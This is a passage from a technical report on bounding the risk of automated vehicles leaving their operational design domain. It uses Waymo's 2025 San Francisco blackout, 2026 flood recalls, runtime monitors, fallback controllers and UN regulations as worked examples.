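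The five listed causes and the allowance for unlisted ones each have a bound, so each of the six bounds needs about 99.2% confidence to give 95% overall. This raises the numerator from 52 to 58 for fog and from 3 to 4.8 for unlisted causes. The proportional increase is larger for a cause that has never occurred than for one the developer has seen many times.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car requested confirmation from a remote employee and waited for the answer before going.

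Waymo (2026) gives the timeline in a later filing to the state's utilities commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble with dark signals. At about 5 pm the requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

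Over the eleven hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also covers the police, fire and emergency departments, counts 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. One stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third was in the way at the substation fire at about 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between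 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, which cancels rides but does not remove cars already blocking intersections.

### Whether the blackout was an exit

If Waymo's region was a list of road and weather conditions that included unlit traffic signals, its cars never left the region. The stoppages would then be failures inside the region, and the bound on harm there would have to cover them. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

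However, the cars' behaviour at dark signals depended on a prompt answer from a person, and at about 5 pm the answers stopped coming promptly. Waymo writes that it introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and that they worked well in smaller outages. A simple calculation shows how a system can pass every small test and then fail in a large one.

Suppose 100 shuttles share two remote operators, who can together answer 120 requests an hour. A shuttle normally sends one request every two hours, but during a power cut it sends four for every hour it spends moving. If the power fails around ten shuttles, the fleet sends about 85 requests an hour, which the operators can handle. If it fails around all 100, the fleet sends up to 400 an hour, and the queue grows until about 70 shuttles are standing still, each waiting about 35 minutes. The queue then stops growing because the 30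 shuttles still moving send about 120 requests an hour, which matches what the operators can answer.

It therefore seems better to call the blackout an exit, with prompt remote help as the condition that failed. Otherwise a developer could point to 7,000 successful crossings as evidence for the region without mentioning the staffing that made them possible. Adding cars without adding operators makes this kind of exit more likely, even if the driving software and the power grid stay the same. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

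SFMTA describes an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers had to call the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response. The hotline is separate from the cars' requests for confirmation, but both depend on Waymo having enough people available in an emergency. A developer estimating how often too few people are available should count the June event too.

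Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, and its product director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars there then don't need to ask for help at dark lights. These changes should make a repeat less likely, though they may not help with another cause of the same overload. In the first days after the outage, experts told Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that they suspected a loss of cellular service. Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the volume of requests instead, but a network failure still belongs on the list of possible causes. Cyprus Mail reported that Koopman was concerned about an earthquake.

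### Floods and road works in 2026

On 20 April 2026, heavy rain flooded a road in San Antonio, Texas. An empty Waymo car detected the water and slowed down but kept going, and the flood swept it into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*). Nobody was hurt. The city's airport got 4.42 inches of rain that day (FOX Weather, *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*).

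Waymo reported the defect to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, on 6 May in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026). On faster roads, a car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to FOX Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Waymo had no final remedy yet, but it had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps as an interim measure. All the affected cars had the update by 20 April (NHTSA, 2026).

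Tighter weather limits shrink the certified domain, so the cars leave it more often unless the operator keeps them off the road when bad weather is coming.

A month later, on 20 May, an empty Waymo car stopped in deep water in Atlanta. CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities* reports Waymo's explanation that the storm developed quickly and the car was stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any warning. Waymo stopped service in Atlanta and, that Friday, extended the pause to Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because of the forecast. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) also lists Nashville, and describes a journalist's ride in Atlanta on 20 May in which the car drove through flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded.

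Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so it made more than two million between the San Antonio and Atlanta floods. Even several flood incidents in that time come to only a few per million trips. But nearly all those trips were on roads that weren't flooding, so the rate is of little use for estimating a passenger's risk during a storm in Atlanta.

Road works have also taken Waymo's cars into conditions they did not handle reliably. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers driving at speed in freeway construction zones. WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November after further incidents, including one in which three cars entered an active construction zone. Waymo replied that none of the incidents had involved an injury or a collision. It then stopped driving on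 freeways in every state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

### Withdrawing service on a forecast

An operator who keeps the shuttles in the depot when fog is forecast prevents the exit instead of responding to it. How much this helps depends on how many exits the forecasts miss, which a developer can count. Suppose forecasts had predicted 32 of the 40 fog arrivals. The upper bound for the other eight is 14.4, or 14.4 / 40,000 = 0.00036 per hour. Cancelling service whenever fog is forecast would therefore lower the bound by about 70%, but it would also cancel service on some mornings that stayed clear.

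The calculation assumes that the operator withdraws the whole fleet every time. On 18 November 2026, nearly a month's average rain fell on central San Francisco in a day. Waymo had followed the storm for hours beforehand and reduced the number of cars on the road, but at least five still got stuck in flooded streets, as Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports. Waymo suspended service only after 11 am. When forecasters predicted more storms and very high tides for the following week, it withdrew service in advance, from 4 am on Monday 23 November.

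The Atlanta flood came before any official warning, and there is no forecast for a substation fire. For such causes, the developer has to rely on the full rate and on the response after the exit.

### One cause, many vehicles

Suppose each of the 100 shuttles has a 0.001 chance of meeting fog in a given hour. Fog covers the whole town, so all 100 meet it together with probability 0.001. If they met it independently, the chance that ten or more would do so in the same hour would be practically zero. In both cases an average of one shuttle enters fog every ten hours, so you can't tell the cases apart from the rate per vehicle.

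The shuttles share their operators, recovery crews and road, so if a developer tests the fallback on one shuttle at a time, the harm-per-exit bound may be far too low when 100 need help together. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, points out that some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Clearing them may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a company whose system treats each car as independent.

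SFMTA expects the risk to grow with the number of vehicles and asks regulators to require more emergency planning for larger fleets. Any bound for a whole fleet therefore has to treat regional causes separately, because multiplying the vehicles' exit probabilities would assume that their exits are independent.

### What disengagement reports can tell

California has long required companies that test automated vehicles to report *disengagements*, occasions when the automated system switches off after a failure or a test driver takes over for safety. The number of disengagements per mile resembles an exit rate, but it can be too high or too low. A cautious test driver may take over on a dry, sunny road well inside the region. The car in San Antonio drove on into the flood, and such an exit may not produce a disengagement.

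The number also depends on how readily a company's drivers intervene and where they drive, so comparing companies is risky. The reports are more useful for the first stage of the estimate, because a description of why someone took over may reveal an assumption missing from the list. A trend within one company can also be informative if its routes and its rules for taking over stay the same.

A driverless car has no test driver to take over. For these cars, California's utilities commission collects data on *stoppage events*, defined as stops of 120 seconds or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo argues that this definition is hard to apply because only an expert's review of each stop can show whether the help was necessary.

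Outsiders also see little of the data. At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo claimed its stoppage figures were confidential. Three weeks later it published the total for the blackout, but it still claims confidentiality for its quarterly reports. SFMTA therefore doesn't know where the stops happened or how long they lasted. Without the figure for an ordinary Saturday, nobody outside the company can work out how many of the 1,593 stops the blackout caused.

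Some public accounts have also mistaken the total number of stops for the number of cars. KQED and the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo cars were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once. The whole evening counts as one event when the developer estimates how often regional causes occur. To estimate how many operators and recovery crews the next event will require, the developer needs to know how many cars were waiting at the same time, which Waymo's published figures don't include.

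## Detecting an exit and responding to it

In the three-state chain, one exit in a hundred ends in harm. This harm-per-exit bound, r, depends on two components of the shuttle. The *monitor* checks during operation whether the shuttle is still inside its certified region, and the *fallback* stops the shuttle once the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose the monitor misses 4% of exits, so that the shuttle drives on as if nothing had changed, and one in five of these missed exits ends in harm. After a detected exit, the probability of harm is only 0.2%. Then

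r = 0.04 × 0.20 + 0.96 × 0.002 = 0.008 + 0.00192 ≈ 0.01.

Harm can follow a detected exit because the alarm came too late, or because the fallback failed although it started in time. Suppose the alarm comes late in 2% of detected exits, and 5% of these late cases end in harm. When the alarm comes in time, the fallback fails to prevent harm in 0.1% of cases. Out of 10,000 detected exits, 200 would have late alarms, and 10 of these would end in harm. The alarm would come in time for the other 9,800, and about 10 of these would also end in harm.

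| What happens | Exits | Ending in harm |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses the exit | 400 | 80 |
| The alarm comes late | 192 | 10 |
| The fallback starts in time | 9,408 | 9 |

Missed exits account for about four-fifths of the harm. Halving the number of missed exits would lower r to 0.006, while preventing all harm from detected exits would lower it only to 0.008.

The developer needs an upper bound for each of these figures, and the bound on the 20% is probably the hardest to get. Getting it requires driving the shuttle into fog with its monitor switched off, presumably on a test track with dummies for pedestrians. A developer who can't do this has to assume that every missed exit ends in harm, which raises r to about 0.042.

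False alarms don't affect r, because the shuttle hasn't left its region, but an unnecessary stop can still hurt someone if a passenger falls or a car hits the shuttle from behind. If the monitor raises a false alarm every 100 hours, and one such stop in 10,000 causes harm, false alarms add one harmful event per million hours. This would double the invented fleet's rate in clear weather, so the developer has to include these events in p, the bound on harm inside the region.

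### What a monitor can check

The simplest monitor compares measured conditions with the limits of the region. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) sets out such limits for a self-parking car. For example, it divides fog into five bands by visibility, with the densest below 60 metres. Engineers can read and check such rules one by one. But a visibility meter on the shuttle's roof measures the air around it, so it gives little warning of a fog bank beyond the next corner.

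Another kind of monitor checks whether the shuttle moves as its model predicts. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed for models with a safety proof, derives a formula from the model that holds only if the model allows the change between successive measurements. Suppose the model assumes that full braking slows the shuttle by at least 0.3 metres per second in every tenth of a second. If the measured speed drops by only 0.1, the proof no longer applies. The check can detect this whether the cause is ice, wet leaves or worn brakes, and nobody has to list these causes in advance. However, it can't reveal ice until the shuttle brakes, and it can't detect a pedestrian whom the camera has missed, because the pedestrian doesn't change the shuttle's motion.

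Camera systems can check for unfamiliar inputs by comparing each new image with the training images, using either simple statistics such as brightness or the activity inside the neural network. An alarm means that the image is unusual, but a network may handle some unusual images correctly and fail on ordinary ones. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, explains that developers still rely on such indirect signs because they often can't measure accuracy directly without knowing the correct answers while the system is running.

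In a simulator, a developer can determine exactly when the system leaves its operational design domain (ODD). The developer can simulate many trips, record only what the real sensors would measure, and mark the moments before each exit. A learning algorithm then searches the measurements for patterns that precede an exit. Torfah and colleagues worked on this approach in 2022, and *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes monitors that use a sequence of observations to predict whether the system is about to leave its ODD, which gives the fallback more time.

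A learned monitor can also learn accidental patterns in the simulated data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use simulated runs to refine the limits for their parking car. Two of the resulting rules cover driving faster than about 57 km/h in heavy rain. They place the car inside its domain when visibility is at most 2.6 km and outside it when visibility is better, which seems to be the wrong way round. An engineer can spot this mistake because the rules are short, but it would be much harder to find in a large neural network.

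### Three monitors on runway images

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared three monitors for a neural network that locates the runway in images taken during landing. They trained the small network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The network had to place a box around the runway, and it passed if the overlap between its box and the correct one made up at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. By this fairly strict standard, it was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

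The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within a standard landing cone, for example no more than three nautical miles from the runway. The second compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges with those of the training images, and rejected images with extreme values. The third compared activity near the network's output with the activity seen when the network answered correctly in training.

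Dario and colleagues report errors and false alarms as shares of all images. The table converts these shares to show how many images each monitor rejected and how many of the network's errors were among them.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Landing cone | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
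| Network activity | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since together they caught about half of the errors, but conclude that they reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems. In the converted figures, the first two monitors did hardly better than a monitor that rejected a fifth of the images at random, which would catch about a fifth of the errors. With all three running, the system rejected two images in five, and the error rate on the rest fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

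The landing-cone check is meant to detect exits from the domain, so it can be useful even though it predicts the network's errors poorly. The network was wrong on 22% of the images from outside the cone, not much more often than on those from inside. But an aircraft outside the cone has left the domain even if the network finds the runway, and the check detects every exit from the cone if the position data are accurate.

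A second test gives a better idea of how often a monitor might miss an exit. Dario and colleagues added artificial fog, blur, noise and brightness to the same images at three strengths. Their domain excludes fog, so every foggy image lies outside it. The image-statistics monitor failed to reject 60% of images in light fog, 21% in medium fog and 5% in heavy fog. The network-activity monitor failed to reject 83% even in heavy fog.

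The network-activity monitor did worst under strong noise. The network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the monitor caught only 6% of these errors, probably because the noise had also distorted the signals the monitor used. The image-statistics monitor rejected all of these images, but it also rejected almost every image under weak noise, where the network was still right on 68% of them. Under medium frosted blur, the image-statistics monitor missed 85% of the errors.

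These figures are for single images, and an aircraft's camera takes many during one landing. Successive images of the same fog look very similar, so a monitor that misses one may well miss them all. If the misses were independent, a monitor that missed 60% of images would miss ten in a row only 0.6% of the time.

### Putting a number on the miss rate

Most monitors score how suspicious the situation looks and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. *Conformal calibration* is a way to choose this threshold so that the miss rate has a known bound.

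Suppose the developer has recorded 99 exits and the shuttle has two seconds to react. For each exit, the developer notes the highest score the monitor reached within those two seconds, then sets the alarm threshold at the fourth-lowest of the 99 scores. If the next exit comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the exit only if its score takes one of the lowest four places, so the probability of a miss is at most 4%. The developer counts a late alarm as a miss and so needs no separate term for late detection, but must then assign every late alarm the higher harm rate of a missed exit.

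The calculation doesn't depend on how the monitor works. A poor monitor can also reach a 4% miss rate, but only with a threshold so low that it constantly raises false alarms.

The 4% is also an average over all the sets of 99 exits the developer might have recorded. If the recorded exits happen to be easier to detect than usual, the threshold is too high and the true miss rate exceeds 4%. A developer who wants 95% confidence has to use the method behind the rule of three. Three of the 99 recorded exits fall below the threshold, which gives an upper bound on the miss rate of 7.8 / 99, or nearly 8%. To lower the bound to 4% with three misses, the developer needs almost 200 exits.

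If fog takes a shuttle outside its certified domain once per 1,000 hours, observing 99 exits takes 99,000 hours, or more than eleven years of driving day and night. Running more shuttles in the same town doesn't help much, because they all encounter the same fog. Cutting a recording into thousands of images doesn't help either, because one foggy morning is one exit. Most developers will have to stage exits on a test track or simulate them.

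### Exits unlike the recorded ones

The bound on the miss rate holds only if future exits resemble the recorded ones. A developer has good reason to doubt that they will, because data from outside the region are scarce.

In the runway test, the image-statistics monitor missed 60% of images in light fog, whereas a developer who had calibrated it on heavy fog would have expected it to miss 5%. If the shuttle's miss rate likewise rose from 5% to 60%, r would rise from about 0.012 to 0.12. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the cameras work better in light fog and fewer of the missed exits would end in harm.

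One option is to raise the alarm before the shuttle reaches the limit. If the region requires visibility of at least 200 metres, the alarm can sound at 250. Both values lie inside the region, where the developer has plenty of data. Suppose the shuttle takes 30 seconds to reach a safe place and stop, and visibility has never fallen by more than 100 metres a minute in the weather records. Then it will stop before visibility drops below 200 metres, unless a fog arrives faster than any in the records.

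A margin helps only if the shuttle can stop faster than conditions change. In the chain, a shuttle at the edge stays there for about a tenth of a second before it returns to the centre or leaves the region. An alarm at the edge would therefore come too late to prevent the exit. It would also sound about every 100 seconds, and in 18 of 19 cases the position error would have shrunk again without intervention.

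*Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* treats a safety case as incomplete until the developer ensures that the system will not leave its domain. This is a sensible aim for speed or location, which the system can control, but not for fog or power cuts.

Developers can also combine monitors that work in different ways. *Learning Monitor Ensembles for Operational Design Domains* (Torfah, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to learned monitors. If two monitors each miss 20% of exits, and their misses are independent, both miss the same exit only 4% of the time. But two monitors that share a camera may both fail in thick fog. Without evidence on how their misses overlap, the developer can only claim that the pair misses at most 20% of exits.

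The three monitors in the runway test together caught 48% of the errors. They would have caught 51% if their misses had been independent, so the misses overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance. This may not hold in other conditions, so it seems safer to calibrate the combination as a single monitor. A visibility meter, a test for unfamiliar images and a check on the shuttle's motion would make a better combination than three tests on the same image.

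Neither approach helps with a cause that nobody has thought of. For such causes, the developer should assume that the monitor misses every exit. The last section gave upper bounds of 0.0013 exits per hour for fog and 0.0003 for unlisted causes. With r at 0.01, fog leads to at most 0.000013 harmful exits per hour. If one unlisted exit in five ends in harm, unlisted causes lead to at most 0.00006, more than four times as many, although the bound on their frequency is much lower. The one-in-five figure comes from tests in fog, so a cautious developer would set r to 1 for unlisted causes.

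### A fallback with its own region

A developer who can't prove that the driving software is safe can put a simpler controller beside it. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally drives and a simple, verified one serves as a backup. A small decision program switches to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. Vin and colleagues class Simplex as a technique for detecting and correcting unsafe behaviour during operation. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, extends the idea to a whole software system by giving each untrusted component a safe substitute.

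The switch has to happen while the shuttle still has room to stop. At 25 mph, the shuttle moves at about 11 metres per second, and if it brakes at 3 m/s², it needs 21 metres to stop. If the decision program runs ten times a second, the shuttle can travel another metre before the program reacts. The complex software may therefore keep driving at that speed only while the shuttle has at least 22 metres of clear road ahead.

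*Model predictive control* can provide similar protection. At every step, the controller plans several seconds ahead, carries out only the first part of the plan, and then plans again. A safer version accepts a new plan only if a path to a safe stop will still exist after that first part. If it can't find such a plan, it follows the path it saved at the previous step, so a controller that starts with a safe path will always have one. Wabersich and colleagues' filter for learning controllers relies on this idea.

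Both methods assume that the model is accurate along the path to the safe stop. That assumption may fail when the shuttle exits its certified region, so the fallback needs its own, wider certified region. This region must include every state the shuttle may be in when the fallback starts, even after a late alarm, and every state it passes through before stopping.

A simple fallback can work in a wider region because it needs less. To stop in its lane, the shuttle needs working brakes and a rough idea of where the lane is, but it doesn't have to recognise a cyclist 50 metres away. Someone still has to test the stop in fog, and testing on a dry road doesn't cover all foggy conditions. On ice, braking might fall to 1 m/s², which increases the stopping distance from 21 to about 62 metres. If the shuttle can see only 40 metres ahead, it can stop within that distance on a dry road but not on ice.

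Suppose 5% of fog arrivals come with ice, and the developer has no evidence of how the fallback performs in these conditions. If we count every detected icy exit as harmful, the probability of harm after a detected exit rises from 0.2% to 5.2%, and r rises from 0.01 to about 0.058. The developer could test the shuttle on ice, or keep it in the depot when forecasters expect freezing fog.

In some places, stopping is dangerous. A shuttle that stops on a railway crossing may be hit by a train, and in San Francisco, stalled robotaxis got in the way of ambulances and fire crews. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues that vehicles need a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions for different kinds of failure. The shuttle's options, from best to worst, might be continuing to the next stop, pulling over at the kerb, and stopping in the lane. Driving to the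 next stop requires accurate positioning and some working sensors, while stopping in the lane requires little more than brakes. The fallback should choose the best option still available, and r has to cover the worst one it may use.

On the railway crossing, the shuttle has to keep moving even after the alarm. The fallback's region must therefore include driving the last few metres off the crossing in poor visibility. If the developer can't show that this works, the driving software has to stop the shuttle before the crossing whenever fog looks possible.

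The shuttle can also leave its region because something on board breaks. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) proposes narrowing the driving domain during operation. The aim, according to Colwell's *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, is to keep as much of the vehicle's function as possible after a failure. If the shuttle loses its radar, for example, it could continue at 10 mph in good visibility. But the narrower region needs its own evidence, including an inside-harm bound for driving without radar. A shuttle travelling at 20 mph when the radar fails is immediately outside the new region, and the time it takes to slow down belongs in r.

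Some exits require a car to drive differently but not to stop. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* discusses a car following another on a motorway when it starts to rain. German learner drivers keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, so 50 metres at 100 km/h. If the following car takes one second to react and can brake at only 4 m/s² in the rain, while the car in front can still brake at 6 m/s², the following car would need a gap of 60 metres. If it slows gently to 95 km/h, which takes about a second and a half, 49 metres is enough.

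Fraunhofer derives one threshold for the car's remaining braking and another for the time the car needs to become safe again. These thresholds determine whether the car may continue or must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre. In the example, the car is exposed for only a second and a half, so slowing down is probably safer than stopping on a motorway in the rain.

### Duties at the limit of the domain

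UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on a motorway but a human has to take over on request. It defines the operational design domain (ODD) as extending only as far as the regulation allows. The French transport directorate quotes this definition in a paper on ODDs (DGITM, 2022).

The requirements depend on whether the car can predict the end of the domain. Before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, it must signal the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. After an unplanned event, such as sudden heavy rain, it must signal the driver as soon as it detects the event. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the highest speed allowed under a 2022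 amendment, a car travels 361 metres in those ten seconds, all of it outside the domain if the exit was unplanned.

Our driverless shuttle has nobody to ask to take over, so it would come under the newer UN regulation for automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists this as Regulation No. 185, adopted in June, and notes that late amendments changed its fallback requirements. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected it to take effect within about a month, but the secretary of the UN working party gives January 2027 in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. January seems more likely, because new regulations under this agreement normally go through a six-month objection period.

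According to a proposal for the official guidance, as reported by GlobalAutoRegs, the new rules specify when a vehicle has to reach a "mitigated risk condition", but not how to reach it or what the final state should be. Under the proposed guidance, the vehicle is expected to be at a standstill with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. The manufacturer has to choose a suitable manoeuvre and show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

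GlobalAutoRegs also lists a June proposal for the parallel global technical regulation. It would require manufacturers to document the limits of their simulation tools and describe how each driving feature responds to failures, which would help in judging a monitor trained in a simulator. The rules may change again, since the UN group plans at least two more rounds of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs lists January 2029 as the deadline for final drafts.

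China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. GlobalAutoRegs reports that if the user of a Level 3 system fails to take over, the vehicle must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes while doing so. Changing lanes may let it avoid stopping in a live lane.

Official incident reports may not show how often a fallback ends badly. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International proposed changing the UN draft's reporting rules in April 2026 because the draft did not require a report when a vehicle reached its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, or came into conflict with other traffic on the way there. A shuttle that stopped on a railway crossing could therefore count as a success. To estimate r, a developer has to keep a separate record of where each vehicle stopped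 and what happened before someone moved it.

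## Combining the bounds over a long horizon

With bounds on harm inside the certified region (p per step), on exits (q per step) and on the share of exits that end in harm (r), the developer can bound the total. Over T steps, the probability of harm is at most

T × (p + q × r).

If there are several causes of exit, each has its own q and r, and the developer adds up the products.

The bound depends heavily on which p and q the developer uses. With r = 0.01 and the three-state chain's worst values of p and q, which occur at the edge, the bound over 1,000 steps is 1,000 × (0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01) = 0.51, which is valid but too high to be useful.

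The barrier certificate gave a much lower exit figure, 0.0000526 per step for a shuttle that starts at the centre. The same method works for harm. Give harm a score of 1 and both the centre and the outside a score of 0. The edge gets the probability that a shuttle there causes harm before it leaves or returns to the centre, which is 0.00001 / 0.95001, or about 0.0000105. The expected score at the centre then grows by 0.0000001 + 0.001 × 0.0000105, or about 0.00000011 per step. Over 1,000 steps the total is

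0.00011 + 1,000 × 0.0000526 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011 + 0.00053 = 0.00064.

The exact probability is about 0.00062. Exits account for five-sixths of the bound. Halving r would therefore lower the bound to 0.00037, while making harm inside the region ten times rarer would lower it only to 0.00054.

### Enlarging the region

A developer can make exits rarer by testing the shuttle with larger position errors, but the states this adds to the region are usually more dangerous than the old ones. Suppose new tests cover errors of up to 70 centimetres instead of 50, and four out of five steps that would have left the old region now land in the band between 50 and 70 centimetres. A shuttle in this band causes harm with probability 1 in 1,000 per step, a hundred times the probability at the edge. It then leaves the enlarged region one time in ten and otherwise returns to the centre.

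| Region | Exit within 1,000 steps | Harm before exit | Harm after exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors up to 50 cm, r = 0.01 | 5.3% | 0.00011 | 0.00053 | 0.00064 |
| Errors up to 70 cm, r = 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 0.00030 |
| Errors up to 70 cm, r = 0.03 | 1.5% | 0.00015 | 0.00044 | 0.00059 |

Enlarging the region halves the total if r stays the same. But the remaining exits all start with an error above 70 centimetres, so r will probably rise. If it triples, most of the gain disappears. The developer has to measure r again for the new region.

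### A budget for the shuttle

Developers can also start from a target for the total and divide it among the terms. Suppose the town accepts at most 50 harmful events per million hours. The table uses the upper bounds from the earlier calculations and assumes that better positioning has cut exits from position error to one in 10,000 hours. (Without that improvement, the chain leaves its region about 1.9 times an hour, which would add 19,000 harmful events per million hours.)

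| Source of harm | Occasions per hour | Share ending in harm | Harm per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in clear weather | | | 4.7 |
| False alarms | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Position error | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Fog | 0.0013 | 0.01 | 13 |
| Unlisted causes | 0.0003 | 1 | 300 |
| Total | | | about 320 |

Almost all of the total comes from causes that nobody has seen yet. Neither better driving software nor a better response to fog can bring it below 50. More shuttles in the same town wouldn't help either, because a regional cause would affect them all at once. But if the developer ran shuttles in ten towns far apart, for 10,000 hours each, and no surprises occurred, the bound for unlisted causes would fall from 300 to 30 and the total to about 50. Power cuts and road works would need their own rows.

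### When multiplying is allowed

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues apply the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ when the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. "Per step" can mean that, whatever has happened so far, the next step goes wrong with probability at most ε. Then at least a fraction 1 − ε of the error-free runs gets through each further step without error, and multiplying is correct. But it can also mean only that, at any given step, the model is wrong in at most a fraction ε of all runs.

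With that weaker meaning, the formula can fail. For example, a model might be wrong exactly once in each of 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps, at a different step each time. At every step it is wrong in one run out of 1,000, so ε is 0.001. The formula gives a 37% chance of a run without errors, but every run has one. Without a bound that holds given the history, a developer can only add up the error probabilities, which guarantees only a 1 − n × ε chance of a run without errors.

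| Steps | (1 − ε)ⁿ with ε = 0.001 | 1 − n × ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| 500 | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 13.5% | no guarantee |

The formulas differ noticeably only where the guarantee is too weak to be useful. To keep the probability of success at 99% over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about 1 in 100,000 under either formula. Adding therefore seems best, because the developer then has less to prove.

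Neither formula is justified when ε is measured as an average over test conditions, for the same reason that an average harm rate doesn't carry over from one step to the next. Dalrymple and colleagues say that it is hard to get long-horizon guarantees from tests because a system's inputs naturally shift over time. If ε grows in proportion to the time since the model was trained, the sum of the errors grows with the square of the horizon, so doubling the horizon quadruples the risk.

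The footnote also assumes a proof that the system always meets its specification in the model. If the verifier shows only that violations in the model have a probability of at most η, the bound becomes (1 − ε)ⁿ − η. This is because, if the model and the real system run side by side, a violation in one is a violation in the other as long as they agree. A real violation therefore requires either a violation in the model or a disagreement.

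SPICE, a learning method from *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022), lets a machine learn by trial and error while a filter replaces any action that, according to a learned model, could lead to an unsafe state within the next few steps. Its guarantee assumes that from every state and after every action, the model's prediction is off by more than a set margin with probability less than δ. If this holds, the per-step probabilities can be multiplied, so the state after i steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ.

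The paper also gives a formula for how accurate the model has to be, but it appears to contain a mistake. For a 1% risk over five steps, the formula would allow the model to be wrong 98% of the time. Solving the theorem's bound gives a maximum error rate of about 0.2%.

The theorem assumes a value for δ but doesn't show how to estimate it. In ten simulated tasks, SPICE had 73% fewer safety violations on average than a similar method with a learned safety critic, but it still had 1,861 on one task during training. Some violations may come from the first round of training, which runs without the filter because there is no model yet. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the filter's simplified linear model and short look-ahead also contribute.

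### Errors that recur and errors made once

A gust of wind can push the shuttle off course in any step, so the risk from gusts grows with the horizon. The developer sets the Lipschitz constant only once, so the chance of setting it too low doesn't grow with the horizon. But if the constant is too low, the error bound may fail at any step and in every shuttle that uses it.

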